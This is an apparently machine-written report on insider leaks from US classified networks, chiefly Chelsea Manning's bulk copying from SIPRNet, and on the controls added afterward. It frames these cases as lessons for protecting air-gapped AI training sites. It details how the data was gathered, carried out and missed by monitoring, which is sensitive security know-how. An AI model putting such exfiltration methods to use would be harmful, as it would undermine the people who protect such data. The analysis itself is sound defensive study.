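# Insider leaks from isolated classified networks: Manning, Snowden and Teixeira, and what they imply for air-gapped AI training sites

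## Isolated classified networks and the people inside them

An insider leak occurs when someone with permission to use protected information removes it. Several of the largest in American history came from computer networks that the US government keeps separate from the public internet. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied military and diplomatic records while stationed in Iraq in 2009 and 2010. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, took documents from its networks in 2012 and 2013. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman in Massachusetts, shared intelligence reports on the chat platform Discord in 2022 and 2023. All three held valid security clearances and had jobs that gave them access to the networks. Some plans for protecting advanced AI systems from theft now rely on the same kind of separation,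 and these cases are among the best public evidence of how it fails.

An air-gapped network has no physical link to the internet or to less trusted networks, so data moves in or out only when a person carries or transfers it. "Isolated network" is a looser term for any network kept apart from the public internet, whether it fills one room or links thousands of sites. The networks in the Manning, Snowden and Teixeira cases were very large.

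### Three networks

SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, is the Defense Department's shared network for material up to Secret, the middle of the three US classification levels (Confidential, Secret, Top Secret). The department built it in the mid-1990s to carry orders, mission plans and intelligence among headquarters and fighting units. Teresa Takai, the department's chief information officer, and Thomas Ferguson, a senior intelligence official, likened it to a classified internet when they explained to the Senate how Manning's material had got out (Takai and Ferguson, 2011, *Joint Statement for the Record*). By March 2011, about a year after Manning's copying, SIPRNet connected roughly 2,000 defence sites and had between 400,000 and 500,000 users in the department. Each site keeps its files on its own local network and chooses which to share with the rest of SIPRNet, mostly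 as web pages that a search engine can find.

JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries Top Secret material and "compartmented" intelligence, which has extra restrictions because it could reveal how an agency obtained it. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs the network, which began in the 1990s as a video link between the agency's headquarters and the Pentagon. Published estimates of its current size differ. In late 2023 the agency's chief information officer, Doug Cossa, said it had over a million users (Breaking Defense, 2023). Ten months later MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported hundreds of thousands. The figures may measure different things, such as accounts and people, and neither dates from Snowden's time.

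JWICS sites are even harder to count, but the Air Force's share gives some idea of the number. Bultman, writing for the Air Force's intelligence arm, described a project to merge over 100 Air Force and Air National Guard sites, which individual commands and units had been running as 38 separate domains. JWICS also carries work that could be done on other networks. In the Department of Defense's *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh*, a senior agency official said many people had made JWICS their daily system because staying on it was easier than switching back and forth to SIPRNet.

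NSANet is the NSA's internal classified network. It holds the agency's web pages, shared file servers and employees' personal storage drives. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) identifies NSANet and JWICS as the two networks from which Snowden took his documents. Official user counts for NSANet are harder to find than for the other two networks. The review describes how a faulty software patch that Snowden installed in June 2012 crashed a group of servers and cut off several NSA sites at once, so the network certainly extended beyond one building.

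### A locked room and a worldwide network

A simple example of an isolated network is a dozen computers in a locked room, connected only to one another. A single list names everyone allowed to enter. The room has one door, so a guard there can watch every way out.

SIPRNet is isolated in another sense. Its sites are in many countries, and the traffic between them travels over long-distance lines. Takai and Ferguson described every connection as "physically protected and cryptographically isolated". Locks and guards protect the equipment at each end, and encryption devices scramble the data before it leaves the site, so anyone tapping the line gets only unreadable data. According to *Secret IP*, a description of the service for military customers, those customers must supply the encryption devices themselves. The network's isolation therefore depends partly on encryption. It is also not quite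 total. In *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, Shachtman (2010) wrote that SIPRNet and JWICS had only the thinnest of connections to the public internet.

Neither the locked room nor the worldwide network is easy to reach from the internet, but an insider can take far more from the network. Someone in the room can take what is there, while someone at a SIPRNet terminal can take whatever any of 2,000 sites has left open to the rest. They can carry it out through whichever site has the weakest controls on removing data, which will normally be their own if they are stationed somewhere improvised. Ferguson admitted as much to the senators, at a hearing whose record the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs published as *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012). Many agencies in the United States had closed their computers' ports to removable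 devices a decade or more earlier, but units in Iraq and Afghanistan had not, and he called many of their systems "cobbled together".

### Who may see what, and how files cross

A clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with information up to a given level. Every SIPRNet user needs a Secret clearance. Under a second rule, called need to know, cleared people are supposed to obtain only the information their duties require. With paper files, the clerk or officer who held a file enforced this rule and could ask why someone wanted it. On a network with a search engine, the check happens only if software performs it. Takai and Ferguson conceded that a large amount of SIPRNet data had little or no access control. Sites that did restrict access mostly used passwords, and administering thousands of them was so laborious that it was hard even to work out who should have one.

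The physical side of the system is the Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room or building approved for handling the most tightly held intelligence. Manning's unit worked in a temporary one in Iraq. A SCIF keeps outsiders away from the screens but does much less to prevent leaks by people authorized to be inside.

Some of those people are privileged users, such as systems administrators, whose accounts give them access to data or settings that ordinary users cannot reach. Networks of this size need many of them. Lynn (2010), then Deputy Secretary of Defense, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* that more than 90,000 people worked full time to maintain the military's classified and unclassified networks. Not all of them had privileged accounts on classified systems, but running such a system requires trusting someone with that access.

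Removable media are discs, USB drives and memory cards that carry files from one machine to another. People use them on isolated networks because they need to move files between networks that aren't connected. An American unit in Afghanistan may have a report on SIPRNet that an allied unit needs, but the allied unit uses a coalition network with no link to SIPRNet. Someone copies the report to a disc, walks to a coalition machine and loads it there. Under strict rules, only a data transfer agent may do this, meaning a person with specific authority to move files between a classified system and removable media or another network. Ferguson told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the department let ordinary users do it in the war zones because it wanted them to move quickly.

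Files also moved from unclassified networks to classified ones. Manning (2013), in the court-martial statement *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry*, described downloading a free compression program on NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network, and carrying it to a SIPRNet laptop on a rewritable disc, without trying to hide the transfer. Discs also served as back-ups, because the field laptops crashed often, the SIPRNet connection was slow and unreliable, and analysts were trained to keep copies. This is a defendant's account, and Manning had reason to stress how normal it all was. Still, it fits the department's finding, in a 2010 review of its own practice, that units in the field relied too heavily on removable storage, which made labelled discs an ordinary sight in a SCIF.

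### The push to share after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed several laws meant to make agencies share information, starting with the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Homeland Security Act of 2002. In 2004 the official inquiry, the 9/11 Commission, concluded that agencies had failed to share information that might together have exposed the plot, and later that year Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. Senator Susan Collins, who co-wrote the 2004 act, said at the 2011 hearing that its purpose was to replace "need to know" with "need to share". Agencies connected their databases and opened them to one another's staff. The State Department, for example, loaded a selection of its diplomatic cables onto a SIPRNet database and left the Defense Department to decide which soldiers should read them.

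People at that hearing already disagreed about how far this caused the later leaks. Critics of sharing argued that separate systems would have kept most of what Manning took out of reach, which is surely true. The committee's chairman, Joseph Lieberman, replied that going back to hoarding information would be "putting an axe to a problem that requires a scalpel". Kshemendra Paul, who managed the government's information-sharing programme, went further. He denied that the breach was mainly about sharing and said that a bad actor had violated the trust placed in him. That explanation seems too easy, since a system with half a million users is bound to have a few bad actors.

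Ferguson's explanation is the most convincing of the three, partly because he was admitting fault in his own department. The department had increased sharing without strengthening monitoring, passwords or the enforcement of rules. "We took a risk," he said. The risk looked tolerable because everyone on the network had passed a background investigation, so the department relied on clearance in place of need to know.

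Better access controls would have solved only part of the problem. Takai and Ferguson pointed out that software can stop a financial analyst from opening large amounts of intelligence, but that a general intelligence analyst or an operational planner needs enormous amounts of data to do the job at all. Even a strict need-to-know rule would still give people in those posts access to a great deal of material.

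### The 2008 infection and the ban on USB drives

Before Manning reached Iraq, the Pentagon had already learned that a device plugged in by one person could compromise its classified networks. By Lynn's account, an infected flash drive was inserted into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East in 2008. The malware, known to analysts as agent.btz, copied itself onto a network of US Central Command, which runs American operations in that region, and spread undetected through both unclassified and classified systems. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pentagon's New Cyberstrategy*, a record of an event with Lynn, he explained that a thumb drive was moving data from the unclassified networks to the classified ones. Until then, he added, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

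The hidden program was discovered when it tried to send coded messages to its maker. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, described this "beaconing" as a signal from deep inside the classified network. As emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* noted, she also reported that the infection had reached JWICS. The clean-up was called Operation Buckshot Yankee.

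Lynn blamed the infection on a foreign intelligence agency and called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever. Shachtman reported that some of the troops who fought it knew the program as a variant of a three-year-old, fairly harmless worm and found the claim of a deliberate attack hard to back up. Lynn wrote that the code set up a position from which data could go to foreign servers and that it was "poised" to deliver operational plans, but he did not write that it had delivered any. The worm got in despite the networks' limited links to the internet, but those limits may well have kept it from sending anything back.

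In November 2008 US Strategic Command, then responsible for defending the military's networks, banned thumb drives and other flash media. Accounts differ on whether the ban covered CDs. *Under Worm Assault, Military Bans Disks, USB Drives* (Shachtman, 2008), citing an internal Army e-mail, listed CDs among the items forbidden on both SIPRNet and NIPRNet. But a Marine Corps office, according to DefenceTalk, told its users to move important files from their drives to CDs, the only transferable storage it still accepted. An Air Mobility Command article said photographers also had to use CDs. They unloaded their memory cards on a computer with no network connection, burned the pictures to a CD and carried it to a networked machine. The first order may have covered all removable media, with CDs later allowed again in practice.

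The Air Mobility Command article also explains that flash drives and CDs were treated differently because a program on a flash drive could start running before antivirus software had scanned it, while one on a CD could not. This distinction makes sense for preventing infection but not for preventing theft, because a disc can carry documents out of a building just as well as a drive can.

Strategic Command relaxed the ban on 12 February 2010. According to *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans* (Garamone, 2010), units fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq had priority, and received small kits of hardware and software to scan and filter what went onto the drives. Personnel could use only drives that the government had bought and inventoried, and only for essential missions. They needed special approval to use them in private computers. The services could set stricter rules. The Army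 at first kept its ban while it studied the matter (Army News Service, *Ban on USB devices in Army remains for now*, 2010), and the Air Force also kept its ban (Hoggatt, *Thumb drives/flash media still prohibited on Air Force network*, 2010).

Nearly all of these measures guard against malicious code being brought in. The exceptions are the limit on private computers and a provision for random audits of users and drives, but even those would mostly catch carelessness. Ferguson later acknowledged that the department had focused on outside intruders.

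### Reaching, gathering and carrying out

A bulk leak from a network like these has three stages. First, the insider needs an account that opens the data, or has to find another that does. Next, the insider gathers thousands of separate records into files in one place. Last, the insider carries the collection out of the building on a disc, a drive or paper.

At the 2011 hearing, Corin Stone, who oversaw information sharing among the intelligence agencies, described a strategy with different controls for each stage. Limits on access make data harder to reach. Auditing and monitoring can show that somebody is gathering far more than usual. Technical limits on copying and transfer, "especially in large quantities," as she put it, hinder both gathering and removal.

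An air gap hinders insiders only when they carry data out. They reach and gather the data inside the network, at the network's full speed. The gap may even make those steps easier if the people in charge trust it and relax the controls inside, and something like this happened on SIPRNet. The gap does remove the most convenient exit, since nobody can e-mail a database from SIPRNet to a newspaper. Someone has to put the data into physical form and carry it out of the building.

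Isolation is a serious obstacle for a remote attacker trying to get data out. The 2008 worm got in on someone's drive, but then had to find a way to contact its operators from a network with almost no outside connection. An insider can carry data out at the end of a shift, so isolation stops insiders only as well as the site controls what its machines can write to and what people take out the door. In the war zones of 2009, the Defense Department had deliberately left both controls loose.

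## 2009–2010: Manning copies SIPRNet databases onto discs

Chelsea Manning deployed to Forward Operating Base Hammer, east of Baghdad, in October 2009 as a junior intelligence analyst. Over the next seven months, she used her own account, a disc burner and two free programs to copy about 490,000 war reports, 250,000 diplomatic cables and 700 files on Guantánamo Bay detainees from SIPRNet and send nearly all of them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents.

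The most detailed account is the long statement Manning read to the court on 28 February 2013, when she pleaded guilty to some of the charges. Alexa O'Brien (2013) published *Transcript*, a version taken down in court, ten days before the Army released its own text, which has some names blacked out. These records use "Bradley Manning" and "he" because Manning asked for that during the proceedings. On 22 August 2013, the day after her sentencing, she announced that she was a woman and that her name was Chelsea.

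Computer records and witness accounts mostly support the dates in Manning's statement where they can be compared, but they fit less well with what she said about her intentions.

### What a junior analyst could open

At work, Manning relied mainly on CIDNE, the Combined Information Data Network Exchange, where US Central Command kept its reporting on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Each war had its own database, with more than a hundred types of record. She constantly used one type, the significant-activity report (SIGACT), a short entry on an event such as a bombing or firefight. The unit involved files the report at once, and higher headquarters correct it over the next day or two.

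Manning's user account gave her access to everything in both databases. *Transcript*, an unofficial record edited by O'Brien, covers her pretrial hearing in December 2011. Captain Casey Fulton of the brigade's intelligence section said there that nothing in Manning's job called for pulling all the data on Afghanistan or researching Iceland or Julian Assange, the head of WikiLeaks. Manning told the court that analysts like her were expected to look "anywhere and everywhere" for information. Both statements are plausible, since her supervisors wanted her to search widely but no assignment required a complete copy of a database. Her access was unlimited, so she decided for herself how much to search and copy.

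The cables were stored on a State Department server. After the 2001 attacks, the Defense Department started a programme to bring diplomatic reporting to soldiers. It launched in 2003 as Horizontal Fusion and three years later became Net-Centric Diplomacy, a web portal on SIPRNet. Courthouse News reported this history from the trial testimony of Charlie Wisecarver, the State Department's former chief technology officer. Cables captioned SIPDIS, short for SIPRNet distribution, went into the portal, where anyone on the network could read them, while those captioned NODIS were restricted to their named recipients. Manning's lawyers estimated that at least a million government employees could open the portal. Wisecarver could not confirm that figure, but said that 20,000 State Department employees could.

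By Manning's account, she learned of the portal in late December 2009, when an officer e-mailed her whole section a link and told the analysts to use the cables in their work. Pretrial testimony identified the officer as Captain Steven Lim and dated the link to January. In June 2012 Manning's lawyer asked Marguerite Coffey, who had supervised the State Department's review of its safeguards after the leak, whether SIPRNet users had needed a password for the portal. She said she was not aware of any, according to O'Brien's *Transcript*.

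A firewall stood between SIPRNet and the portal, but it let in every SIPRNet user. Gerald Mundy's *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013), a written account that both sides accepted in place of his testimony in court, explains that the firewall controlled connections only by the computer's address. Any limit on what a particular person could read had to be set in the portal itself. Mundy, who had managed the State Department's firewalls, found no evidence that Manning had used any tool to get past them.

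### Gathering the files

Manning's first bulk copy looked like a backup, and she maintained that it had begun as one. In late December 2009 she started exporting the Iraq SIGACTs a month at a time, leaving each export to run while she did other work. The Iraq data took about a week to export, and the Afghanistan data took another. She compressed both tables with a program she had brought over from the unclassified network, and they fit on one CD-RW, a rewritable compact disc.

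David Shaver, the Army's forensic examiner, later found the two tables on a memory card. *Witness* (O'Brien, 2011), which compiles Shaver's pretrial testimony partly from another observer's notes, lists their contents as 91,000 reports from Afghanistan and 400,000 from Iraq, covering six years. A CD holds about 700 megabytes, so on a full disc each report would have had about 1.4 kilobytes, enough for a paragraph or two of compressed text. Video or high-resolution imagery would have filled the disc quickly, but the most revealing records of both wars were short texts.

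Manning said she made the copy only as a backup and decided later, while at home on leave, to publish it. Some of Shaver's evidence points to an earlier decision. He found more than 100 searches for "WikiLeaks" from one of her workstations, starting on 1 December 2009, several weeks before the exports. The memory card also held a note to accompany the reports, describing them as possibly "one of the more significant" documents of the time. The note's file date was 9 January 2010, two weeks before her leave began, although her statement says she wrote it while preparing to approach the *Washington Post*. File dates can be wrong, but this one suggests she was thinking about publication by the time the disc left the building. Her intent would hardly have mattered to anyone monitoring the exports, since an innocent backup and a theft would have produced the same traffic.

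Manning used wget, a free program that downloads material from web servers, to collect the detainee files and the cables. Given a list of addresses, wget can download each file unattended, so the user doesn't have to open and save documents one at a time through a portal. She downloaded wget on an unclassified laptop in the SCIF, burned it to a disc and copied it to her SIPRNet workstation. This is consistent with Shaver's logs. According to *Content, access, and value of the State Department cables*, a trial report on a website run by Manning's supporters, he testified that wget appeared on the classified machine shortly after a download on the unclassified one.

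On 7 March 2010 Manning gave wget a list of links to the detainee files, which were assessments of individual prisoners written for the commander of US Southern Command. On 28 March she started downloading the cables with it, again in the background, and the download finished on 9 April. It covered the oldest cables in the portal through those dated 28 February 2010.

A spreadsheet on one of her workstations shows how she prepared a batch. The first column held the record numbers of 10,000 cables, and the second held the wget command to fetch each one. Another sheet contained the figure 251,288, one more than the number of cables WikiLeaks published.

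Network traffic records show that 11.2 gigabytes passed in about three months between Manning's two workstations and the servers holding the cables, the detainee files and Central Command's records. The busiest days were 28 and 30 March and 8 and 9 April, which is consistent with her statement. Shaver counted around 800,000 connections to the State Department's portal between 7 March and the end of May. Uncompressed, 11.2 gigabytes would fill sixteen CD-RWs, but text compresses well, and some of the traffic was probably overhead. Manning said that the cables fitted on one disc, while the appeals court wrote of several.

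In *United States v. Manning* (FindLaw), the court also wrote that the larger file of cables was corrupted, so Manning could not send WikiLeaks everything. That is hard to reconcile with the 251,287 cables WikiLeaks published. Manning gave a more plausible account, saying that the corrupted file was a smaller update covering March and April 2010, which she downloaded on 3 May and never managed to replace. Shaver found a file of about 10,000 cables on her workstation and also suspected that corruption had kept them from being published.

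### From the SCIF to WikiLeaks

The USB ports on both of Manning's workstations were disabled after the 2008 ban on flash drives, but the machines had disc burners and the software to run them. Captain Thomas Cherepko, who managed the brigade's networks, testified that there was no technical restriction on burning classified files to a disc, and that the only safeguard was trust that a soldier would not do it.

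The unit needed the burners to share information with Iraqi forces on disc. Fulton said that soldiers were allowed to burn discs only for this purpose. But Manning described labelled backup discs lying in the conference room for the whole section to use, so if Fulton's rule existed, nobody seems to have enforced it.

On 8 January 2010 Manning took the disc of war reports from the conference room, put it in the cargo pocket of her uniform and walked out with it at the end of her shift. She copied its files to her personal laptop in her living quarters and returned the disc at the start of her next shift, so a check of the shelf the next day would have found nothing missing. Before going on leave she moved the files to her digital camera's memory card, which she carried to her aunt's house in Maryland.

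From there she contacted the press. A reporter at the *Washington Post* did not seem to take her seriously, and nobody at the *New York Times* returned her message. On 3 February she uploaded the reports through the WikiLeaks website, using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The appeals court dates the upload to January, but Manning's date of 3 February fits better with the order of events she describes.

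After that she took the disc out repeatedly. The table follows her statement, and the month for the air strike files is approximate because she did not give a day.

| 2010 | What was on the disc |
|---|---|
| 8 January | SIGACTs from Iraq and Afghanistan |
| 15 February | A cable from the embassy in Reykjavik; video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad |
| 4 March | Papers on fifteen people held by the Iraqi police |
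| 7–8 March | Detainee assessments; an Army report on WikiLeaks |
| 22 March | Two documents from an agency she does not name |
| March or April | An investigation and videos of a 2009 air strike in Afghanistan |
| 10 April | Diplomatic cables up to 28 February |
| 3 May | Cables from March and April (file damaged) |

Manning gave a more colourful version in an online chat in May 2010, writing that she would bring in a music disc with a label such as "Lady Gaga", erase the songs and write compressed files in their place. The statement instead describes a properly marked disc in a pocket. She may have used different methods on different days, or she may have been showing off in the chat. In both versions, nobody looked at what was on the disc. She also wrote in the chat that people carried unmarked discs to and from the networks all the time, and that "everyone did".

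Her colleagues' testimony supports that part. A disc with a pop singer's name on it would not have stood out in that room, because the brigade's shared drive, an 11-terabyte server on SIPRNet, held music, films and games alongside years of classified documents. Cherepko deleted the music when he found it, but it kept reappearing, and he knew of nobody who had been punished.

### Software nobody had approved

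Whether Manning was allowed to have wget became a serious issue at the trial. Only administrators could authorize programs on the SIPRNet machines, and Cherepko said they had not approved wget. Allen Milliman, the contractor who maintained the analysts' laptops, was the only person on site with administrator rights, yet he had found programs that soldiers had put on their desktops themselves. He agreed that technicians could have set up the laptops to refuse new software but had not. Under questioning, he accepted that one reason was that he worked for the soldiers, not the other way around.

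Shaver testified at trial that wget had no Certificate of Net Worthiness, the Army's approval for software on its networks, but that lacking one did not make a program forbidden. *The Programs Manning Used Weren't Prohibited* (2013), a CounterPunch article sympathetic to the defence, based its argument on that answer. Analysts also ran a chat program, mIRC, from their desktops because they needed it to talk to other units, and witnesses disagreed about whether it was part of the standard installation.

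The Army's practice was laxer than its written rules. The appeals court noted that Army regulations banned unauthorized free software and that users had to sign a policy forbidding unapproved programs. When prosecutors wanted the copy Manning had signed, Cherepko could not find it. The brigade had kept paper forms for more than 2,000 users in folders and mislaid some, including Cherepko's own.

### What the logs recorded

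Several systems recorded Manning's downloads. The portal's web server logged each request for a cable, with the computer's address, the time and the document. Albert Janek, who managed these records, said in his *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013) that State Department staff reviewed them about once a quarter, usually to count the organizations using the department's products. That count would not have shown that one person had downloaded a quarter of a million cables.

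The server logs from the main download, which ran from 28 March to 9 April 2010, were missing. On 15 June 2010 Janek helped Army investigators copy the logs from the first half of 2009 and those from 30 April 2010 onwards, which included the small update of 3 May. Shaver testified that a server problem had made the portal's logs from before May 2010 unavailable. For the main download, investigators had to rely on the State Department's firewall logs and on military traffic records known as CENTAUR. Both showed which machines had connected and when, and CENTAUR also showed how much data had moved.

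State Department staff checked the firewall logs every day during the download, and the logs contained evidence of it. Mundy explained that the checks were for troubleshooting, to make sure the system was recording data as intended.

A daily count of connections from each computer would probably have flagged Manning's machine. Shaver reported more than 149,000 connections from it in a single day, or nearly two a second around the clock. When the judge, Colonel Denise Lind, asked whether a person could do that without software, he answered, "Maybe if they were really dedicated, ma'am." However, Shaver had not examined the traffic of other machines in the SCIF, so the trial produced no baseline showing how unusual hers was. The SIGACT exports would have been harder to spot, since downloading and mapping those reports was part of her job.

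### Warnings before the arrest

Manning's supervisors had other reasons to worry about her. Fulton knew of an incident with a sergeant in December 2009. Sergeant Chad Madaras, who shared her workstation, had seen her slam down a chair and, another time, stare at her screen without responding when a superior called her name. A few months later Fulton saw her curled up on the floor while a senior sergeant, Paul Adkins, talked to her. None of this was evidence of disloyalty or a leak, and the defence had an interest in blaming her commanders. But Army rules required leaders to report such incidents involving anyone with a clearance. Fulton agreed that the Army could act on a report immediately, and testified that someone should have made one in December. A suspension that month might have cut Manning off before the first disc went out on 8 January.

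Adkins was one of two people responsible for those reports. The Army later demoted him, and he declined to testify at the hearing.

On 15 March 2010 WikiLeaks published a secret Army report about WikiLeaks itself, which Manning had sent. Two days later Peter Artale, a web developer at the Army Counterintelligence Center, listed every computer that had opened the report on the center's classified website. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *United States vs. PFC Bradley E. Manning* (2013), an unofficial trial transcript, the list included both of Manning's workstations, with four visits between 1 December and 7 March. Artale did not know whose they were. The list alone could not have proved anything, because many people had a legitimate reason to read the report. But Artale had compiled it eleven days before the cable download began, and by his account the center's parent unit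 passed it to investigators after they had made contact.

After WikiLeaks released the helicopter video on 5 April, Fulton, Manning's officer, told Manning that it could not be the same one that the section had on its shared drive. On 25 April Manning e-mailed Fulton links to both so that Fulton could compare them. Fulton testified that she did not know the videos were the same until after Manning's arrest.

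### Adrian Lamo and the arrest

On 8 May 2010 Manning's superiors removed her from the SCIF after she struck another analyst. She lost access to SIPRNet but could still use the unclassified network. About five days later she downloaded some 74,000 military e-mail addresses from it. Prosecutors offered no evidence that she had sent them to anyone.

On 20 May she began an encrypted online chat with Adrian Lamo, a hacker with a criminal conviction whom she had never met. Using the name bradass87, she told him that "the air gap has been penetrated", and described copying data from classified networks and sending it to a white-haired Australian. She listed the air strike files, the Iraq war reports, the Guantánamo papers and the cables. Lamo went to the authorities on 25 May. Courthouse News' *Witness Ties Bradley Manning to Wikileaks* reported that he gave the chats to law enforcement and to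 *Wired* magazine. According to O'Brien, the Army detained Manning on 26 May. It placed her in formal pretrial confinement at the end of the month.

The chats also gave investigators their starting point. Shaver said he had planned his examination around the items mentioned in them, and the Army collected the State Department's server logs three weeks after Lamo's call. Investigators could then find in the records what Janek's quarterly reviews could not, because they knew which two computers to look for. Without Lamo, the published documents and Artale's list might eventually have led to Manning. She had already been sending files for almost four months when Lamo called.

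eWeek's *Army's Lax Security Revealed in Manning Hearing on WikiLeaks Breach* reported that the Defense Department disciplined fifteen military staff. Cherepko was among those reprimanded. In March 2011 a general admonished him for failing to have the brigade's network properly certified, a procedure he said nobody had trained him to carry out.

### Verdict and sentence

Lind heard the case without a jury. In addition to the charges Manning had admitted, Lind convicted her on seventeen counts, including six under the Espionage Act, five for stealing government property and one for computer fraud. Lind acquitted Manning of aiding the enemy, the most serious charge.

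The computer fraud count depended on Manning's use of wget. Manning had permission to read the cables, so her lawyers argued that she could not have "exceeded authorized access" by reading them with a different program. Lind and later the appeals court disagreed because wget had bypassed the portal and gone directly to the server, which the rules did not allow. The appeals court conceded that clicking through the portal for each cable would have been a different issue. An insider could have copied the same cables by hand without committing that offence, although sending them to WikiLeaks would still have been a crime.

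On 21 August 2013 Lind sentenced Manning to 35 years, a dishonourable discharge and loss of pay, with credit for 1,293 days, including 112 for unlawful treatment before trial. Major General Jeffery Buchanan approved the conviction and sentence the following April, according to MPR News' *Manning's conviction, 35-year sentence upheld* (2014). On 17 January 2017 President Barack Obama left the conviction in place but commuted the sentence to time served plus 120 days, making her due for release that May.

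### How much harm it did

The government's case for serious harm relied heavily on what the documents could reveal. The appeals court said the data Manning could access included military tactics, unit locations, code words and the names of people secretly cooperating with US forces. Fulton confirmed that the war reports described how troops responded to roadside bombs. The State Department set up a Persons at Risk group in late 2010 because of the danger to individuals.

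Manning argued that a SIGACT loses its sensitivity within two or three days, once the unit has moved on or the event is public. That may be true of a report on a single firefight, but it is less convincing for six years of reports in one searchable file, which an enemy could use to study how American units usually behave. The cables were the only material she was "not absolutely certain" could not harm the United States, though she expected embarrassment more than damage.

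The sentencing hearing produced much weaker evidence of deaths than officials had implied when they first warned of blood on WikiLeaks' hands. Robert Carr, a retired brigadier general who had led the Pentagon's review of the leak, said the Taliban had claimed to have killed an Afghan because of the disclosures, but he acknowledged that the man's name was not in them and that he knew of no one who had been killed because the files named them. Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's under secretary for management, testified that foreign contacts had become less willing to speak frankly to American diplomats, a harm that is credible but hard to measure. Three years after publication, the government could not name in open court anyone who had died because of the leak, though evidence of deaths or lost sources may have been presented in the closed sessions.

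## 2010–2012: New limits on discs and drives after Manning

The Army detained Manning in May 2010, but the Defense Department did not order a general review of its safeguards until 12 August, two and a half weeks after WikiLeaks published the Afghan war reports. Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, then commissioned one study of the department's information-security policy and another of how units abroad handled classified material. emptywheel's *One Year After Collateral Murder Release* argued that the government had wasted more than two months, because Manning had already described the copying in chats with Lamo. Army investigators had collected server logs in June, but the department did not start shutting off disc burners until September.

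### Closing the disc drives

Both studies recommended stopping people from taking large amounts of data off SIPRNet, which Takai and Ferguson called "the most expedient remedy". It was quick because nobody had to decide who should read what. Gates said on 30 November that Central Command had begun disabling CD and DVD writing in September and that the rest of the department was now doing the same (U.S. Department of Defense, 2010).

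The wider order had gone out three days earlier, on the eve of WikiLeaks' first release of diplomatic cables. US Cyber Command, which defends the military's networks, told units to immediately disable writing to removable media on SIPRNet. The Army admitted in a notice passing on the order, *Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet*, that unauthorized transfers "routinely occur" on classified networks. Manning had written much the same to Lamo. eWeek reported that the department called the ban a "temporary technical solution" in a memo of 28 November, and that the Air Force told its staff to suspend all SIPRNet transfers on removable media.

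Technicians enforced the ban mainly with the Host Based Security System (HBSS), software that runs on each workstation and reports the workstation's settings to a central point. One component blocks writing to discs and drives and reports any attempt to get around the block. On machines with permission to write, it reports each write as it happens. Where HBSS was missing, technicians deleted the disc-burning software, removed the drives or blocked external devices in the computer's configuration files. Those methods prevent copying but don't alert anyone to a failed attempt.

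The department had been installing HBSS since 2008. Ferguson told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that when Manning did the copying, about 40 percent of systems in the continental United States had the software, and it was not available in the war zones. By late 2010 it ran on some 60 percent of the department's classified network, according to the U.S. Army's *Officials condemn leaks, detail prevention efforts*, and Gates said that most of the finished work was in the United States. The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show how fast installation progressed. But the field, where Manning had done the copying, was clearly getting the software last. Takai and Ferguson expected to finish installing it on SIPRNet in June 2011.

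### The machines that could still write

By the Senate hearing on 10 March 2011, the department had disabled writing to removable media on all but about 12 percent of its SIPRNet machines. Takai and Ferguson described the exempted machines as "few". If there was roughly one machine for each of the department's 400,000 to 500,000 SIPRNet users, that would be about 50,000 to 60,000 computers. Takai said they were largely in deployed areas, so the exemptions were concentrated at sites like Manning's, where units still had to move files to coalition networks and weapons systems.

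The department did change how people used those machines. It set up kiosks, computers reserved for copying, and put them under two-person control, which means that two authorized people must take part in a sensitive action and each can see and stop what the other does. Ferguson told the senators that units could move data just as fast this way as when everyone could copy. If he was right, the department gained very little in 2009 by taking the risk of leaving the burners open to everyone.

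A kiosk would have been a real obstacle for Manning, because she would have had to bring a quarter of a million cables to a shared machine and explain them to a colleague. The colleague might not have asked many questions, since people in her section left labelled discs lying in the conference room. A second person also sees little more than a compressed archive's name and size unless they open it. Takai and Ferguson gave kiosks only as an example of "strict controls" and did not say how many of the exempt machines had them.

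Neither witness discussed printers or systems administrators. An administrator can usually reverse a setting in a configuration file, and somebody has to run HBSS and choose which machines it exempts. The ban therefore restricted ordinary users most. An administrator who got around it might still have left a trace in the central reports, but that would have mattered only if someone else read them.

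### Smart cards and audit software

The server logs in Manning's case identified computers, so investigators had to work out who had used them. To fix this, the department began issuing smart cards to SIPRNet users. Each card carries a digital credential that proves its owner's identity to the network, using a system called public key infrastructure. Takai and Ferguson planned to issue 500,000 cards by the end of 2012 and to make every SIPRNet web server require them by mid-2013.

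People on the department's unclassified network already logged in with such cards, so even on this schedule, identity checks would remain stricter there than on the classified network for about two more years. Takai attributed some of the delay to limited capacity at the secure factory that made the cards and to the need for a card reader on every computer, including those on ships. Officials then had to decide which data people in each role should be able to access, which she said would take more time.

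Manning had permission to be on the network, so a card would not have kept her out. It would have put her name on each request for a cable, which might have deterred her.

At the hearing, Senator Collins complained that her credit card company could spot an odd charge almost instantly, while the military had missed a quarter of a million downloads in less than two months. She and Lieberman had written a 2007 law that required military and intelligence agencies to install audit tools on classified systems. The department's closest equivalent was the Audit Extraction Module, software the NSA developed to pick suspicious events out of the logs computers already keep and report them to the network's operators. Takai and Ferguson planned to pilot it in the summer of 2011. Some intelligence agencies used commercial tools that could do much more, but the two officials said these were expensive even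 on small, uniform networks.

Ferguson also addressed the warnings that Manning's supervisors had not acted on. He said that training had not taught supervisors which behaviour to worry about, and that some who did suspect a problem were afraid that reporting it would reflect badly on them. The department was rewriting the training. Training can teach supervisors what to look for, but it is harder for it to remove their fear of reporting.

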